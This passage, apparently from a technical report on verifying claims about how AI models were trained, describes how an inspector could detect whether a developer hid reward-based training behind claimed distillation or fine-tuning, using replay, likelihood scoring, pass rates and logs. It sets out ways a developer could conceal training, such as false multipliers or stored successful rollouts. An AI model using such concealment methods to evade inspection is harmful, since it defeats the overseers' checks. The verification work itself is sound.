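If the prover claims distillation, the verifier can load the teacher, run it once over the samples and recompute every multiplier. If the prover added a task reward to the teacher's grades, subtracting the recomputed grades should leave a remainder that is constant within an attempt and differs between good and bad attempts. Real training programs clip and rescale these numbers, so the verifier would need the code to interpret them.

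The prover could declare false multipliers, so the verifier should also replay the segment, as in the retraining checks of Choi and colleagues. If the declared multipliers reproduce the next checkpoint, the prover almost certainly used them or something close to them. Replay doesn't show whether the model generated the training data, so the verifier also needs to score the data's likelihood.

Neither would settle the case of the 10,000 solutions if the prover had stored successful rollouts and then done ordinary fine-tuning on them. The replay would succeed without revealing that a reward had determined which solutions were kept. To check for this, the verifier could run the solutions. Raw samples like those of Zhang and colleagues should fail about as often as the model usually does on such problems, while successful rollouts should pass nearly every time. A publisher's solutions should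 also mostly pass, so a high pass rate is informative only together with a match.

The discarded attempts would be more direct evidence, and large training systems may record them for ordinary engineering reasons. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a service that logs every token as the model generates it, so that an interrupted answer can resume where it stopped. Restarting interrupted answers from scratch would favor short ones, because they are less likely to be interrupted. A separate log records each command an agent runs in its sandbox (the isolated environment where it works) and the command's result, in enough detail to reproduce a past session.

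A prover who claims the solutions came from a publisher won't offer sampling logs for them, but the inspector could ask for the logs of everything the matching checkpoint generated and search those. Running software tests on 160,000 attempts would also leave many sandbox records. However, a developer has no engineering reason to keep these records long after training ends, so the rules would have to require it to keep them from the start.

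If the prover shows that the match came from distillation, the inspector should next request the teachers' own training transcripts. The inspector can then score and replay those in the same way, and may find the task rewards there.
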